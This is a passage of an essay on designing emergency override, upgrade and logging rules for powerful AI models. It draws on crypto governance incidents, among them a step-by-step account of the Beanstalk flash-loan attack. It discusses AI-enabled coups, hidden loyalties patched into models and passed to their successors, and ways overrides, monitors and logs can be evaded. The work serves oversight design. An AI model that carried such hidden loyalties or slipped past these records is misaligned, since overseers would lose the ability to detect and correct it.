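*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that very capable AI could let a few people, or even one, seize a state. Today even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could replace these people would remove that check if they obeyed one leader. The argument concerns systems that are better than top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. A company might be able to run millions of copies of such systems by 2030.

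Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. An override that releases the weights could give its user exclusive access. An override that permits corrections could be worse, because the person who writes an emergency patch could use it to insert a hidden loyalty. If the altered model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them long after the emergency permission had expired. Davidson and colleagues expect such loyalties to be very hard to detect, especially when a project is far ahead of the people overseeing it.

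Their claims are forecasts, made in 2025, about systems more advanced than those that existed then. They also suggest that leaders might consider seizing power only after seeing a clear opportunity. If that is right, a badly guarded override is dangerous even if its holder is honest, because the holder may change or be replaced.

### Stretching or causing an emergency

Someone or something has to determine when an emergency exists. Elem and Talmon borrow two options from constitutional theory: an emergency begins either when a measurement crosses a threshold or when an institution declares it. People can broaden a declaration to cover what they already wanted to do, and anyone who can influence the measurement can trigger the emergency.

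In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior US commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him, so that an attack on Washington could not prevent retaliation. But the commander who would gain this power also had to judge whether the conditions for it were met. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a major Soviet military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the President, even if the cause was a communications fault. An AI developer allowed to act alone when other keyholders "cannot be reached in time" would likewise both judge whether that condition was met and gain the power if it was. Unlike a military commander, whom the President can dismiss afterwards, the developer may answer to none of the other keyholders.

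A dispute at Sky, a lending service on Ethereum formerly called MakerDAO, shows how hard it can be to judge a declared emergency from outside. In February 2025, Sky's voters approved an urgent change outside the normal schedule. Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (2025) justified the change as protection against "potential governance attacks". The vote also shortened the enforced delay before approved changes take effect. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* reports that the change let people borrow much more against MKR, Sky's voting coin, and raised the fee for doing so from 12% to 20%.

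Sky's founder, Rune Christensen, said the change was needed to stop a group of investors from taking over. A critic replied that Christensen had moved personal loans from other services to Sky, where the coins pledged as security could still be used to vote. Both accounts could be true, because a person who warns of a real threat can also benefit from the response. The change was still put to a vote of coin-holders, whereas a developer with a one-party override wouldn't have to persuade anyone.

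In the five-keyholder example, suppose the developer may patch the model alone when it is "causing serious harm". A model with many users is probably causing some serious harm on most days, so the developer could nearly always justify patching it alone. The developer could overuse this power without acting in bad faith, as the Norwegian hospitals' routine use of exceptions showed.

Allowing the override only when a measurement, such as the rate of dangerous answers, reaches a set level would make it harder to use for other purposes. But the developer could still hide a known flaw and report it when two keyholders are away, and the cloud company could cause an outage that only an emergency change would fix. It would be difficult to prove that either had acted deliberately.

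### Using a stop as extortion

A party that can only stop the model may still control how it is changed. If the auditor can stop the model without the other parties' agreement, it can threaten to do so unless they sign the version it prefers. The key service then receives four valid signatures, just as it would if no one had been threatened.

A person could also profit from a stop without making any threat. MakerDAO's emergency shutdown module let holders of MKR close the whole service by depositing 150,000 coins, more than 15% of the supply. The module destroyed the deposited coins. According to Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, the module was meant to protect a minority from a malicious majority, or to stop thieves from exploiting a critical bug.

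The research note *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, which used data from June 2022, calculated whether someone could make money by triggering it. The attacker would borrow MKR and sell it, trigger the shutdown, and buy the coins back after the price collapsed:

- Destroying 150,000 coins at $1,500 each would cost $225 million.
- Selling 110,000 borrowed coins at $1,500 and buying them back at $75 would earn about $157 million.
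- The attacker would lose about $68 million.

On the same assumptions, the attack would have been profitable with a threshold below 104,500 coins. The note added that an attacker backed by a state might not care about the loss. In a real emergency, honest holders would do better to sell their coins than to destroy them. The high price therefore deterred the people the module was meant for, but not necessarily the most dangerous attackers. The note suggested that the community consider disabling the module.

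In May 2025, voters disabled the emergency shutdown by setting the number of coins needed to trigger it to infinity (Sky, 2025). MakerDAO's *Legacy Executive Proposals* records that the change took effect on 19 May. Elem and Talmon attribute the decision to the risk of malicious triggering and the huge effort of unwinding the service. Sky gave no reason in the proposal, which also began replacing MKR with a new coin, so housekeeping may have played a part.

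The same vote added a tool that lets Sky's voters cancel approved changes before they take effect. This helps if voters discover a mistake, but it doesn't protect a minority from a malicious majority, which would have no reason to cancel its own plans. The old module didn't reliably protect a minority either, because the majority could disarm it. Sky's documentation warned that voters would probably do this if they saw deposits building up.

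An AI auditor might have to put up a deposit, which it would lose if reviewers found that it had stopped the model without good reason. That would discourage extortion, but an honest auditor with incomplete evidence might hesitate to stop a model that was doing harm. Employees of a keyholder could also bet against the developer's shares before a stop, so keyholders would need rules against this.

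### Renewing temporary powers

Israel has been under a declared state of emergency since 1948 and has renewed the declaration repeatedly. Elem and Talmon point out that the validity of some Israeli laws may depend on the declaration, which gives the government a reason to keep renewing it even without a new threat.

An AI system could develop the same dependence. Suppose four keyholders let one of them, the developer, patch the model alone for 30 days during a series of attacks. The developer builds its maintenance schedule around quick patches and stops preparing the documents that the other keyholders need for a normal vote. When the 30 days are up, ending the power would leave the model without a working repair process, so the keyholders renew it. Each later renewal seems sensible for the same reason, and after a year the developer still controls every change.

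Making an override power difficult to renew gives power to whoever can block the renewal. Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, has an eight-member security council that can cancel malicious decisions after a vote but before they take effect. The council's power was due to expire on 24 July 2026. avsa.eth explains in *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* that the council could not extend its own term.

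The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal* reports that the vote to renew the Security Council failed after Nick Johnson, a co-founder who controlled about half of the active voting power, voted against it. Johnson supported having a council, but not with those members. Two weeks later, according to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council Weeks After Founder Blocked*, he filed the proposal to install a newly elected council, on which he has a seat, and voters approved the proposal.

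Johnson does not control the new council. Canceling a decision takes five of its eight members, up from four, and the council includes a prominent critic of recent moves to concentrate power at ENS. But the council exists to stop malicious votes, and Johnson, the person best placed to win any vote alone, was also able to decide whether it continued. The five keyholders would face a similar problem if the auditor's power to stop the model expired every year unless four of them renewed it, because any two could end that power by not responding.

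### Stealing or borrowing the emergency key

If each of the five keys independently has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, a thief has about a 1 in 20 million chance of getting the four needed for an ordinary change. Adding one emergency key that can make the same change on its own, with the same 1% risk, raises the chance to about 1 in 100, so the 4-of-5 rule then adds almost nothing to security against theft.

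Raising the threshold for the emergency path doesn't necessarily help. In April 2022 an attacker used the emergency procedure of Beanstalk, a service on Ethereum that issued a coin meant to be worth a dollar. Ordinary proposals needed a majority, and took effect only after voting had closed. An emergency proposal needed two thirds of the votes, but could take effect after one day, while voting was still open. As gmhacker.eth explains in *Hack Analysis*, the attack worked like this:

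1. The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds, and waited a day.
2. The attacker borrowed more than $1 billion through flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction.
3. Depositing this money in Beanstalk gave the attacker more than two thirds of the votes.
4. The attacker triggered the emergency procedure, took the funds and repaid the loans.

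Steps two to four happened in one transaction, so nobody could intervene. The attacker kept about $77 million. The Paypers quotes the project's leaders as saying that their vote-counting method did not resist flash loans. The emergency path had the higher threshold but was easier to use, because someone could meet it by holding the votes for a few seconds. Beanstalk then replaced coin-holder voting with a group of signers.

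People can temporarily acquire a seat among five AI keyholders, though not for just a few seconds. A deputy might be on call for a weekend, or a delegate might vote for an absent colleague. The key service could count a key in an emergency only if its owner had registered it at least a week earlier. That rule would block a key registered by a last-minute ally, but also a genuine replacement for a key lost the day before.

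### Overrides that can only restrict

Many of these routes aren't dangerous if the emergency power can only block actions. ENS (2026) explains that its council can cancel a decision during a two-day waiting period, but can't propose or edit anything through that process, or move money from the treasury. The council's charter also allows it to cancel decisions only under listed conditions, such as when a vote was won with borrowed coins. Five members who seized the council's power could obstruct ENS, but couldn't use that power to take its money.

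The finance service StakeWise moved towards this kind of design after using a much stronger power in November 2025, when it destroyed a thief's stolen tokens and reissued them. DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds* describes how the emergency group gave a wallet temporary control of the tokens for the rescue and revoked that control afterwards. The same steps would have worked against any honest user. StakeWise's *Renounce osETH & osGNO Token Contract Ownership From the DAO Address* proposed giving up the underlying power permanently and keeping the emergency group only to block malicious decisions. Alea Research (2025) lists the vote as running from 5 to 12 December.

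Giving up a power after using it removes the temptation to use it again, but also means it can't help the next victims. StakeWise's proposal acknowledged that this would also hinder development, because nobody could then authorise new software to create or destroy the tokens. The team therefore suggested delaying the change on one network until a planned feature was in place. Such a delay can be reasonable, but there will usually be another planned feature that could be used to justify extending it.

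Even a power that only restricts can be used for extortion, and someone who can cancel pending changes can also cancel a repair. MakerDAO's *Emergency Spell for Emergency Shutdown Governance Vulnerability* (2023) explained that someone could have changed one of the service's programs after an emergency shutdown and stolen the assets it held. The AI equivalent would be a shutdown that also disabled the alarms or the log.

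It isn't always clear what counts as a restriction. A command to disable a tool restricts the model, but a command to disable the filter that blocks dangerous answers removes a restriction. Aarne and Petrie discuss a ratchet that works in the other direction, where the rules on AI chips can only become more permissive. It would protect owners from abusive new rules, but nobody could make them install a security fix. A ratchet that only allows new restrictions can't deliver a correction either.

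### When only a correction will help

Stopping a faulty model is a poor remedy if a hospital depends on it. Someone has to change the model quickly instead, and whoever has the power to do that can also misuse it.

Limiting what the emergency power covers helps with some faults. Elem and Talmon describe how Curve, an exchange, lets its emergency committee halt certain payments of new coins but not freeze users' deposits or withdrawals. Similarly, an AI developer could be allowed to adjust a filter in an emergency but not the model's weights. This is safer because other people can read a short filter rule but not billions of changed weights. But the developer could still write a filter that exempts its own requests, and a filter may not fix a fault that runs through the whole model.

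One party could trigger the override and another use it. Suppose the auditor has to declare an emergency before the developer can install a patch. If each has an independent 5% chance of abusing the power, the chance that both do is 0.25%, compared with 5% for the developer alone. That is still about 80 times the 0.003% chance that four of the five keyholders would abuse it. The arrangement also fails if the developer pays the auditor's fees, or if the auditor is one of the missing keyholders.

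An override power can expire too soon. The theft that led to StakeWise's rescue, in November 2025, was from Balancer, an exchange whose team could pause some of its pools only for a fixed period after launch. The team paused the newer pools and contained the loss there, but the period had already ended for older ones. Elem and Talmon recommend ending such powers only after security milestones, such as a long period without serious bugs. Someone then has to judge whether the system has reached those milestones, and the holder of the power will often have a reason to say that it hasn't.

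An emergency patch can stay in place after the permission to install it expires, so it needs its own expiry date. The keyholders could require a normal vote on the patch within 72 hours, but they also have to decide what happens if fewer than four approve it.

| What happens without four approvals | Who gains control |
|---|---|
| The patch stays | The developer and the auditor can change the model permanently |
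| The old version returns | Any two keyholders can bring back the fault by refusing to sign |
| The model stops | Any two keyholders can turn it off by refusing to sign |

If people can manage without the model for a few days, stopping it is probably the safest default. If they can't, keeping the old version running may be tolerable when the fault affects only one tool and the keyholders can disable that tool. When the fault runs through the whole model and people can't do without it, the keyholders must choose between a faulty model and one that two parties changed without the others' consent.

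## Can override and upgrade rules be fixed in advance in attested code?

The keyholders can at least make that choice before an emergency and store the resulting rules where no single party can secretly change them. With only a contract, the developer could break the agreement and alter the model before the others could go to court. If the rules are part of the program inside the enclave, the program rejects any request that breaks them.

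Attestation makes this possible, because an enclave's measurement can cover the rules as well as the rest of the code:

1. The keyholders agree on the source code, including the approvals that each action needs.
2. Each keyholder builds the program on its own computer and computes the measurement. The results match only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same program.
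3. The data centre starts the enclave, and each keyholder compares the attestation with its own result.
4. Only then do the keyholders hand over what the enclave needs, such as the key to the weights.

From then on, the program carries out only the requests its rules allow. It can't have an administrator's login or a hidden maintenance command, since either would be a way around those rules.

The measurement has to cover everything that could change the program's behaviour. If it covered only the main program, someone could edit a separate file of rules without the keyholders noticing. Internet Computer's *Trusted Execution Environments* describes a blockchain network in which the measurement of each release includes the start-up settings. Those settings include a fingerprint of the file system, so changing any file changes the measurement.

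### The upgrade problem

Even a one-line bug fix changes the enclave's measurement, and the new version may then be unable to read the old version's secrets. An enclave stores secrets between restarts by sealing them, which means encrypting them with a key that the processor derives from a secret in the chip and from the enclave's identity. Intel's SGX enclaves have two identities, one that is a fingerprint of the exact code and one that identifies whoever signed the code for release (Intel, 2016). The table adds a third option, in which a key service releases the secret to any version on an approved list.

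| What the secret is tied to | After a bug fix | Who can gain access to the secret |
|---|---|---|
| The exact code | The new version can't read it | Nobody, except through the old version |
| The publisher's signature | The new version can read it | Whoever can sign as the publisher |
| A list of approved versions | The new version can get it once it is on the list | Whoever can change the list |

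Suppose the developer publishes the five keyholders' key service. If the weights' key is tied to the developer's signature, the developer can sign a version with no voting rules, and that version can open the key. Tying the key to the exact code prevents this, but then even all five keyholders can't repair the service without losing the key, unless the old version has a function for passing the key to a new version. Intel's simplest sealing function uses the signer's identity by default, so a programmer who doesn't consider which to use gives the publisher control.

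With a list, the group can decide by vote which versions may have the key. A service that runs on many machines needs both the old and new versions on the list during an upgrade, because the machines don't all change at once. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025) recommends adding the new version before the upgrade starts and removing the old one after it succeeds. If the upgrade fails, the operators remove the new version. While both are on the list, an attacker can use whichever is weaker, so an upgrade that closes a security hole gives full protection only after the old version is removed from the list.

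### Microsoft's constitution in code

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is working software for services that several organisations, called members, govern together. It runs on enclaves, called nodes, which keep copies of a shared ledger. Members write their rules in a short program called the constitution. Microsoft's *Governance* explains that the constitution lists the actions members may propose, checks that each proposal is well formed, counts the votes and carries out the proposals that pass.

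The vote-counting part can express many rules. Microsoft's samples include a strict majority, which is three votes when there are four members, and a strict majority with a veto for every member. Members can change the constitution at any time, but only under the rules of the existing one.

A vote in CCF is a small program. In an example from Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal*, a member's vote approves any proposal to renew a node's certificate for 365 days or less. Whenever a new vote arrives, CCF reruns all the votes on that proposal using the latest data. An AI keyholder could therefore submit a vote that counts as a yes only once a passing test result is on the ledger. CCF also records votes unencrypted, which helps auditors but would let a coercer with access to the ledger check whether a victim had obeyed.

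To upgrade a service with three nodes, members first vote to trust the new code's measurement. Operators then start three new nodes, members vote to admit them, and operators retire the old ones in turn. Finally, members remove the old code from the list. Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* says the service typically stops accepting changes for only a few seconds, while a new node takes the lead. Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* warns that if operators stop most of the old nodes before the new ones join, too few may be left to form the majority needed to admit new ones. The nodes would then be deadlocked even though every member agreed to the upgrade.

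If most of the nodes fail anyway, the operators can start a new network from a saved copy of the ledger, as Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* describes. At first only the public part of the ledger is readable. Members vote to accept the new network, then submit their recovery shares, and CCF unlocks the private part when it has enough of them. If nobody sets a threshold, CCF requires a share from every initial member, so one lost share would block recovery, just as one lost share ruined the cryptologists' election. Members can vote to change the threshold to any number from one upwards, so under a majority constitution, three members out of five could lower it from five to one.

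Two experimental features, which need no shares or votes, can together bring a service back when its members are unreachable. One lets a node reopen secrets it sealed earlier on the same processor. The other lets the nodes find the most complete copy of the ledger and restart the service by themselves. But with both in use, a member could no longer keep the service off by withholding a share. If the nodes can't reach one another, the automatic restart can also produce two competing copies of the service.

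Microsoft acknowledges a more basic weakness in one of its sample constitutions, which lets an "operating member" approve new code and add nodes without a vote. The constitution can forbid this member from adding other members or completing a recovery, but the member could install code that ignores the constitution. Taking away the power to install code would also prevent the member from applying urgent security patches. Microsoft says it is working on a service to reduce this problem.

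The same weakness would affect any policy for an AI system. If five keyholders must agree to change the rules, but three can replace the program that enforces them, then three can effectively change the rules.

### Lists of approved code on a public blockchain

Some services keep their list of approved code in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can inspect. Lit Protocol does this for Chipotle, which runs in an enclave. Whenever the enclave starts, a key service checks its attestation. According to Lit Protocol's *On-Chain KMS*, the key service then looks up the operating system, the application, the hardware device and its own measurement in two public contracts. It releases the keys only if all four are listed.

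To approve a new version of the application, two of four signers must add its fingerprint to the list. They are supposed to confirm that the program was built from reviewed source code, recompute the fingerprint from the configuration file that names the exact build, and examine the changes. Approval takes effect immediately, without a timelock, but a separate process must then start the new version.

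Lit says that no single party can install code. That may be true of individuals, but Lit calls the group's members "Lit signers", so one company appears to control all four signing keys. Another company, Phala, controls the list of operating systems, and two of its three signers can change it. The operating system helps to record which application has started, so a malicious operating system might be able to record an approved application while running another. If so, Phala's signers are part of a second path to the keys.

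Old versions of Chipotle stay on the list until two signers remove them. This makes a bad update quick to undo, because returning to the previous version needs no vote. But whoever can start the enclave can also bring back an old version with a known security hole.

Phala recommends more caution to companies that use its software. Its *On-chain Governance Model* suggests five to seven signers from at least two organisations, a threshold of two thirds, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours. Nobody can skip the delay, even to remove a version found to be vulnerable. Phala says this is intentional, so that people can review every change. But these protections are optional. In the simplest arrangement in Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts*, one administrator can use their key to change the list immediately.

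It would probably be better to delay additions but let removals take effect immediately. Removing a version can interrupt a service, but it doesn't give anyone new access, unless the only version left on the list is an older and weaker one. Removal also wouldn't stop an enclave that already has its keys.

### Rules about future rules

The flexHEG proposal would put a similar update process into AI chips. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for it, which computes a fingerprint of the new firmware, checks each signature against a list of authorised signers, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. It counts each signer only once, so one party cannot reach k by signing repeatedly. The threshold could depend on the type of update. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a number within a permitted range might need fewer signatures.

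Rollback protection stops an owner from reinstalling old rules. The chip keeps a version number in protected memory and rejects firmware with a lower one. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could exploit this by delaying its own update until its rivals had installed theirs. The rivals couldn't go back, so for a time only that state could break the new rules. If rules expired after a set time, that would limit how long the state could wait.

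An update can also change who approves later updates. Davidad wants this so that a system run by one or a few governments can add more later without new hardware. That requires "a quorum to change the quorum". Davidad also wants updates to be able to irreversibly rule out some later policies, so that the authorities can credibly promise never to restrict certain kinds of computing.

These two requirements conflict if a later quorum can undo the promise. Permanent limits must therefore block every future update from changing them, even to correct a mistake. They are also hard to write. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on rules that favour or harm particular states. A program can't easily check for this, because a limit on one type of chip may look neutral but mainly affect one country.

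The ratchet mentioned earlier, which only lets rules loosen, is easier to build. The authorities could let owners decline updates, since most owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. But the authorities then couldn't add a type of control that the first version lacked.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a ratchet might make sense after a major AI incident, when states might ban all computing jobs above a moderate size, then add exceptions as they learned which uses were safe. But more efficient training methods could eventually make jobs below the limit dangerous, and the ratchet would prevent the states from lowering it.

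### A policy for the five keyholders

The five keyholders could combine these ideas in a short policy that adds a sixth organisation, an independent evaluator whose key counts only for patches.

```
for each request:
    n = number of different keyholders with a valid signature on it

    STOP            allow if n >= 1
                    end the stop after 72 hours
                    limit: one stop per keyholder in any 30 days

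    NORMAL CHANGE   allow if n >= 4

    PATCH           allow if n >= 3 and the evaluator has signed

    CHANGE POLICY   allow if n = 5
                    wait 30 days before the change takes effect
                    cancel it if any keyholder withdraws

    anything else   refuse
```

A normal change might be a new version of the model, and a patch is an urgent repair to the model or its filters. Replacing any enclave code that enforces the policy counts as changing the policy, because of the weakness Microsoft describes. The policy could also require a receipt from an outside log before a patch takes effect. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that each party is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others.

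| Action | Who must sign | Smallest group that can block it | Chance that too few are in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72-hour stop | Any one keyholder | All five | 0.00003% |
| Normal change | Any four keyholders | Two keyholders | 2.3% |
| Patch | Any three keyholders and the evaluator | The evaluator, or three keyholders | 5.1% |
| Change of policy | All five keyholders | One keyholder | 22.6% |

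The patch procedure fails more often than a normal change because it always needs the evaluator, but it is still useful as a second route. If an urgent repair can use either procedure, the chance that neither can go ahead because too few parties can be reached is only 0.2%. However, the second route also raises the chance that a coercer can force a change to the model, from 0.003% to about 0.009% if each of the six parties has an independent 5% chance of giving in.

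**A lost key.** If the auditor loses its key, stops and patches still work and a normal change needs all four of the other keyholders, but nobody can change the policy because that takes all five signatures. The draft doesn't say how to replace a key. If a replacement counts as a normal change, the other four can change the policy by first giving the auditor's vote to an ally. If it counts as a policy change, it needs a signature from the lost key. A public delay, like the one suggested for guardians, would be better. Four keyholders could propose a replacement, which would take effect after 30 days unless somebody used the old key to cancel it.

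The auditor might have a working key but ignore ordinary requests. If it cancelled each attempt to replace it and then went silent again, the policy could never change. Two silent keyholders would also block normal changes, but the other three could still repair the model with the evaluator's help. If the evaluator were silent too, those three could only stop the model for limited periods.

Someone who coerces one keyholder can turn the model off for 72 hours in every 30 days (10% of the time) and can veto any policy change. Controlling two keyholders is enough to block normal changes as well. The 30-day timelock lets a victim withdraw a forced signature if the victim is free by then. Patches have no delay, so a coercer who controlled three keyholders and the evaluator could install an altered model immediately.

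**A flaw in the enclave** is the hardest test. Suppose the program sometimes counts one signature as four. The repair replaces code that enforces the policy, so it needs all five signatures and then takes 30 days. The five keyholders can take turns stopping the model, but for at most 15 of those days. For the other 15, the model would run with a flaw that anyone who knew about it could exploit. The cloud company could cut the power for longer, but that relies on one party's cooperation.

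A faster procedure for repairing the enclave would weaken the rest of the policy. If three keyholders and the evaluator could replace the enclave's code, they could remove the rule requiring five signatures. The evaluator could confirm that the text of the rules was unchanged, but would also have to check that the rest of the program still followed them. As a compromise, the policy could let all five keyholders and the evaluator together shorten the delay to 24 hours, but at least one of the six would be unreachable 26% of the time.

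The repaired program also needs the key to the weights. The old program can pass the key on only if it contains a function for that, and the flaw might be in that function. Recovery shares like those in CCF would provide a backup, but if any four keyholders can rebuild the key from their shares, they can also run the model on ordinary computers, where no enclave enforces the policy. If rebuilding the key takes all five shares, losing one makes the backup useless.

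Mathematical proof could make such flaws less likely. Davidad says that HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, showed in the 2010s that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs, and he expects AI to make this much easier. A policy of a few dozen lines would be a good candidate for such a proof. The proof could establish that the program never accepts three signatures where the policy requires four, but not that requiring four was sensible.

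### Balancer's expired pause

A program can follow its rules and still fail its users if the rules were badly chosen. For example, the exchange Balancer had a time limit on its power to pause its pools of coins. The limit protected users from a team that might later freeze their money, but it also applied during a theft.

On 3 November 2025, attackers used a rounding error to take more than $100 million from Balancer across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) puts the total at over $125 million, including losses at other services based on Balancer's code.

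The error affected two generations of pools, v5 and v6. ForkLog, citing Balancer's developers, reports that most of the damage was to v5 pools, whose pause period had expired. Hypernative, a monitoring service, automatically paused the v6 pools. Rekt News' *Balancer* says that Hypernative's emergency controls had triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert. A minute later, every v6 pool that Balancer could pause was frozen. According to AMBCrypto, this protected $19.3 million while the attacker kept draining the v5 pools.

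People also recovered some of the stolen money. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, count about $8 million recovered by volunteers and Balancer's own rescue efforts, in addition to what StakeWise recovered.

This is unusually direct evidence for keeping a power to stop, because both generations of pools had the same flaw and faced the same attack. The comparison is imperfect because the pools may have held different amounts and the attackers may have chosen the older ones first. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that Balancer has since given its new pools extended pause powers and round-the-clock monitoring.

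The pause expired on a date chosen in advance, even though the pools still held a lot of money. The power to briefly stop an AI model should probably last as long as anyone runs the model. Limits on the length and frequency of stops would protect users better than an end date. An end date makes more sense for powers to change the model, which can do more harm if misused.

### What code cannot judge

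Software could trigger Balancer's pause because an attack on a blockchain leaves public traces within seconds. Most AI emergencies are harder to recognise. A program inside an enclave can count signatures, check measurements and, with a reliable clock, enforce a delay. It can also detect when a model tries to open a forbidden connection. But it can't reliably tell whether the model is giving subtly dangerous advice, or whether a patch has made the model more honest. The keyholders could have a second AI model judge such questions, but anyone who could deceive or alter that model could then declare an emergency or hide one.

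The program could instead act on signals from outside, such as an incident report from a regulator's server. It can check which key signed the report, but not whether the report is true. Someone who stole the regulator's key or tampered with its sensors could produce a false report. If the program required two of three independent sources to agree, and each had a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of a false emergency would fall to 0.7%. It would also be sensible to let outside signals trigger only a short stop, never a release of the weights or a change to the model. A forged signal could still shut down a service that people depended on.

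The five keyholders' policy avoids this problem by not mentioning emergencies. It specifies who may approve a patch and leaves those people to decide whether one is needed. But the program can't distinguish a genuine repair from any other change that three keyholders and the evaluator call a patch, so the policy's reliability depends on the evaluator's judgment and independence.

### The chip maker's keys

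All of these checks depend on the company that made the processor. Lit's key service, for example, accepts an attestation as genuine if it can trace the certificates back to Intel. Lit's signers and contracts therefore couldn't stop someone with Intel's signing keys from certifying a fake enclave. Lit also keeps a list of approved devices, which might stop a thief who had broken into a single unlisted chip. But someone with Intel's keys could probably forge the identity of a listed device.

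A secret sealed on one machine depends less on the processor maker's honesty than a secret that a key service will release to any machine with a valid attestation. Intel says that every SGX processor contains a key Intel doesn't know, and that the processor uses this key to derive its sealing keys. But if the processor breaks, the sealed secret is lost unless there is a copy elsewhere.

The chip's firmware raises a similar upgrade problem. CCF's members can vote to set a minimum firmware version for AMD's processors, as Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide* explains. This prevents an operator from going back to a version with a known vulnerability. But a minimum also allows later versions, so members still have to trust whatever AMD signs next. Requiring one exact version would block a malicious update, but it would also block an urgent security fix.

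Attackers with physical access to a machine can also sometimes extract secrets from its enclaves, whatever policy the code contains.

The keyholders could reduce their dependence on one company by splitting the key that decrypts the weights between two key services, one running on Intel processors and the other on AMD processors. A flaw in either company's processors would then expose only half of the stored key. But the machine that runs the model needs both halves, and the maker of its processor could still certify a fake machine.

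## Can logs and later review hold the user of an override to account?

The five keyholders' policy leaves people to decide whether a patch is an emergency repair. Somebody therefore has to check afterwards whether they decided honestly, using a record that the people under review can't rewrite.

An ordinary log file won't do, because whoever administers the machine can edit it. The EU's AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, tells makers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logs. But providers keep the logs that are under their own control, and the article on record-keeping doesn't mention protection against later editing. (An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.)

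### From a hash to a log

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bytes called a hash, usually 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

In the simplest tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. But to check entry 50 against the newest hash, a reviewer has to work through every entry in between.

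A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes the check much shorter. For a log with four entries, A to D, the operator computes:

```
h1 = hash(A)    h2 = hash(B)    h3 = hash(C)    h4 = hash(D)
h12 = hash(h1, h2)              h34 = hash(h3, h4)
root = hash(h12, h34)
```

The operator publishes the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator provides h4 and h12. A reviewer who has C can compute h3, then h34, then the root, and compare it with the published root. This inclusion proof takes two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

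The operator can also prove that it has only added to the log. Suppose it adds entries E and F, whose combined hash is h56. The new root is hash(old root, h56), so a reviewer who kept the old root needs only h56 to check the new one. If the operator had secretly changed entry B, hashing the reviewer's old root with h56 would not produce the new root. Proofs for logs of other sizes need a few more hashes but are still short.

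Somebody must keep the log's old root hashes. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* warns that without them, an operator could alter a record and recalculate the whole tree, and nobody could detect the change.

### Witnesses

An operator could also keep two logs. Suppose the cloud company runs the log and its own officer uses an override. The company could show the enclave a log that contains the request and show the reviewers one that leaves it out. Each log would pass all the checks above.

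Witnesses make this harder. A witness is an independent server that stores the latest root it has received from a log and signs a new root only after checking that the new log extends the old one. The enclave and the reviewers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes adding a witness-signed log to a working service that looks up people's encryption keys. The whole change took fewer than 500 lines of code, and collecting signatures from two of three witnesses delayed each new entry by less than a second. A public specification, *tlog cosignature*, defines the signature format, so AI keyholders wouldn't have to invent one.

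The overlap between any two groups of signers matters more than the number of witnesses. If a log has n witnesses and each version needs k signatures, an operator can maintain two conflicting versions only if at least 2k − n witnesses sign both. Honest witnesses never sign both, but the operator can show different versions to different honest witnesses.

| Witness rule | Dishonest witnesses needed for two versions | Missing witnesses that block new entries |
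|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

Under a 2-of-3 rule, a log's operator needs only one dishonest witness to show different readers different versions of the log. In Valsorda's service, one of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, the organisation that runs the log, so in principle Geomys could do this without outside help, at least until somebody compared the versions. The five keyholders could each run a witness and use a 4-of-5 rule. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) describes an alternative in which several enclaves each keep a full copy of the log, and a reader asks all of them and compares the answers. This works as long as the reader can reach at least one honest enclave.

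### Entries that nobody made

These proofs show that nobody has changed an entry since it was recorded. An override that nobody recorded is a different problem.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for monitoring groups of AI agents, puts recorders at five points that an agent must pass through, such as tool calls and memory writes. Each recorder keeps its signing key in an enclave and numbers its entries consecutively, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. An agent that used a channel without a recorder would leave no gap, and neither would a thief who copied the weights by tampering with the hardware.

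The outside services that an AI agent uses can also keep a record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that whenever an agent calls such a service, the service should sign a receipt for what it observed and publish it, encrypted, in a witnessed log. If the cloud company's officer cut the model off from an outside tool, the tool's provider could record the disconnection independently. Figuera concedes that the service might suppress receipts or collude with the agent's operator, and that it has little incentive to take part.

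### Recording the request before acting

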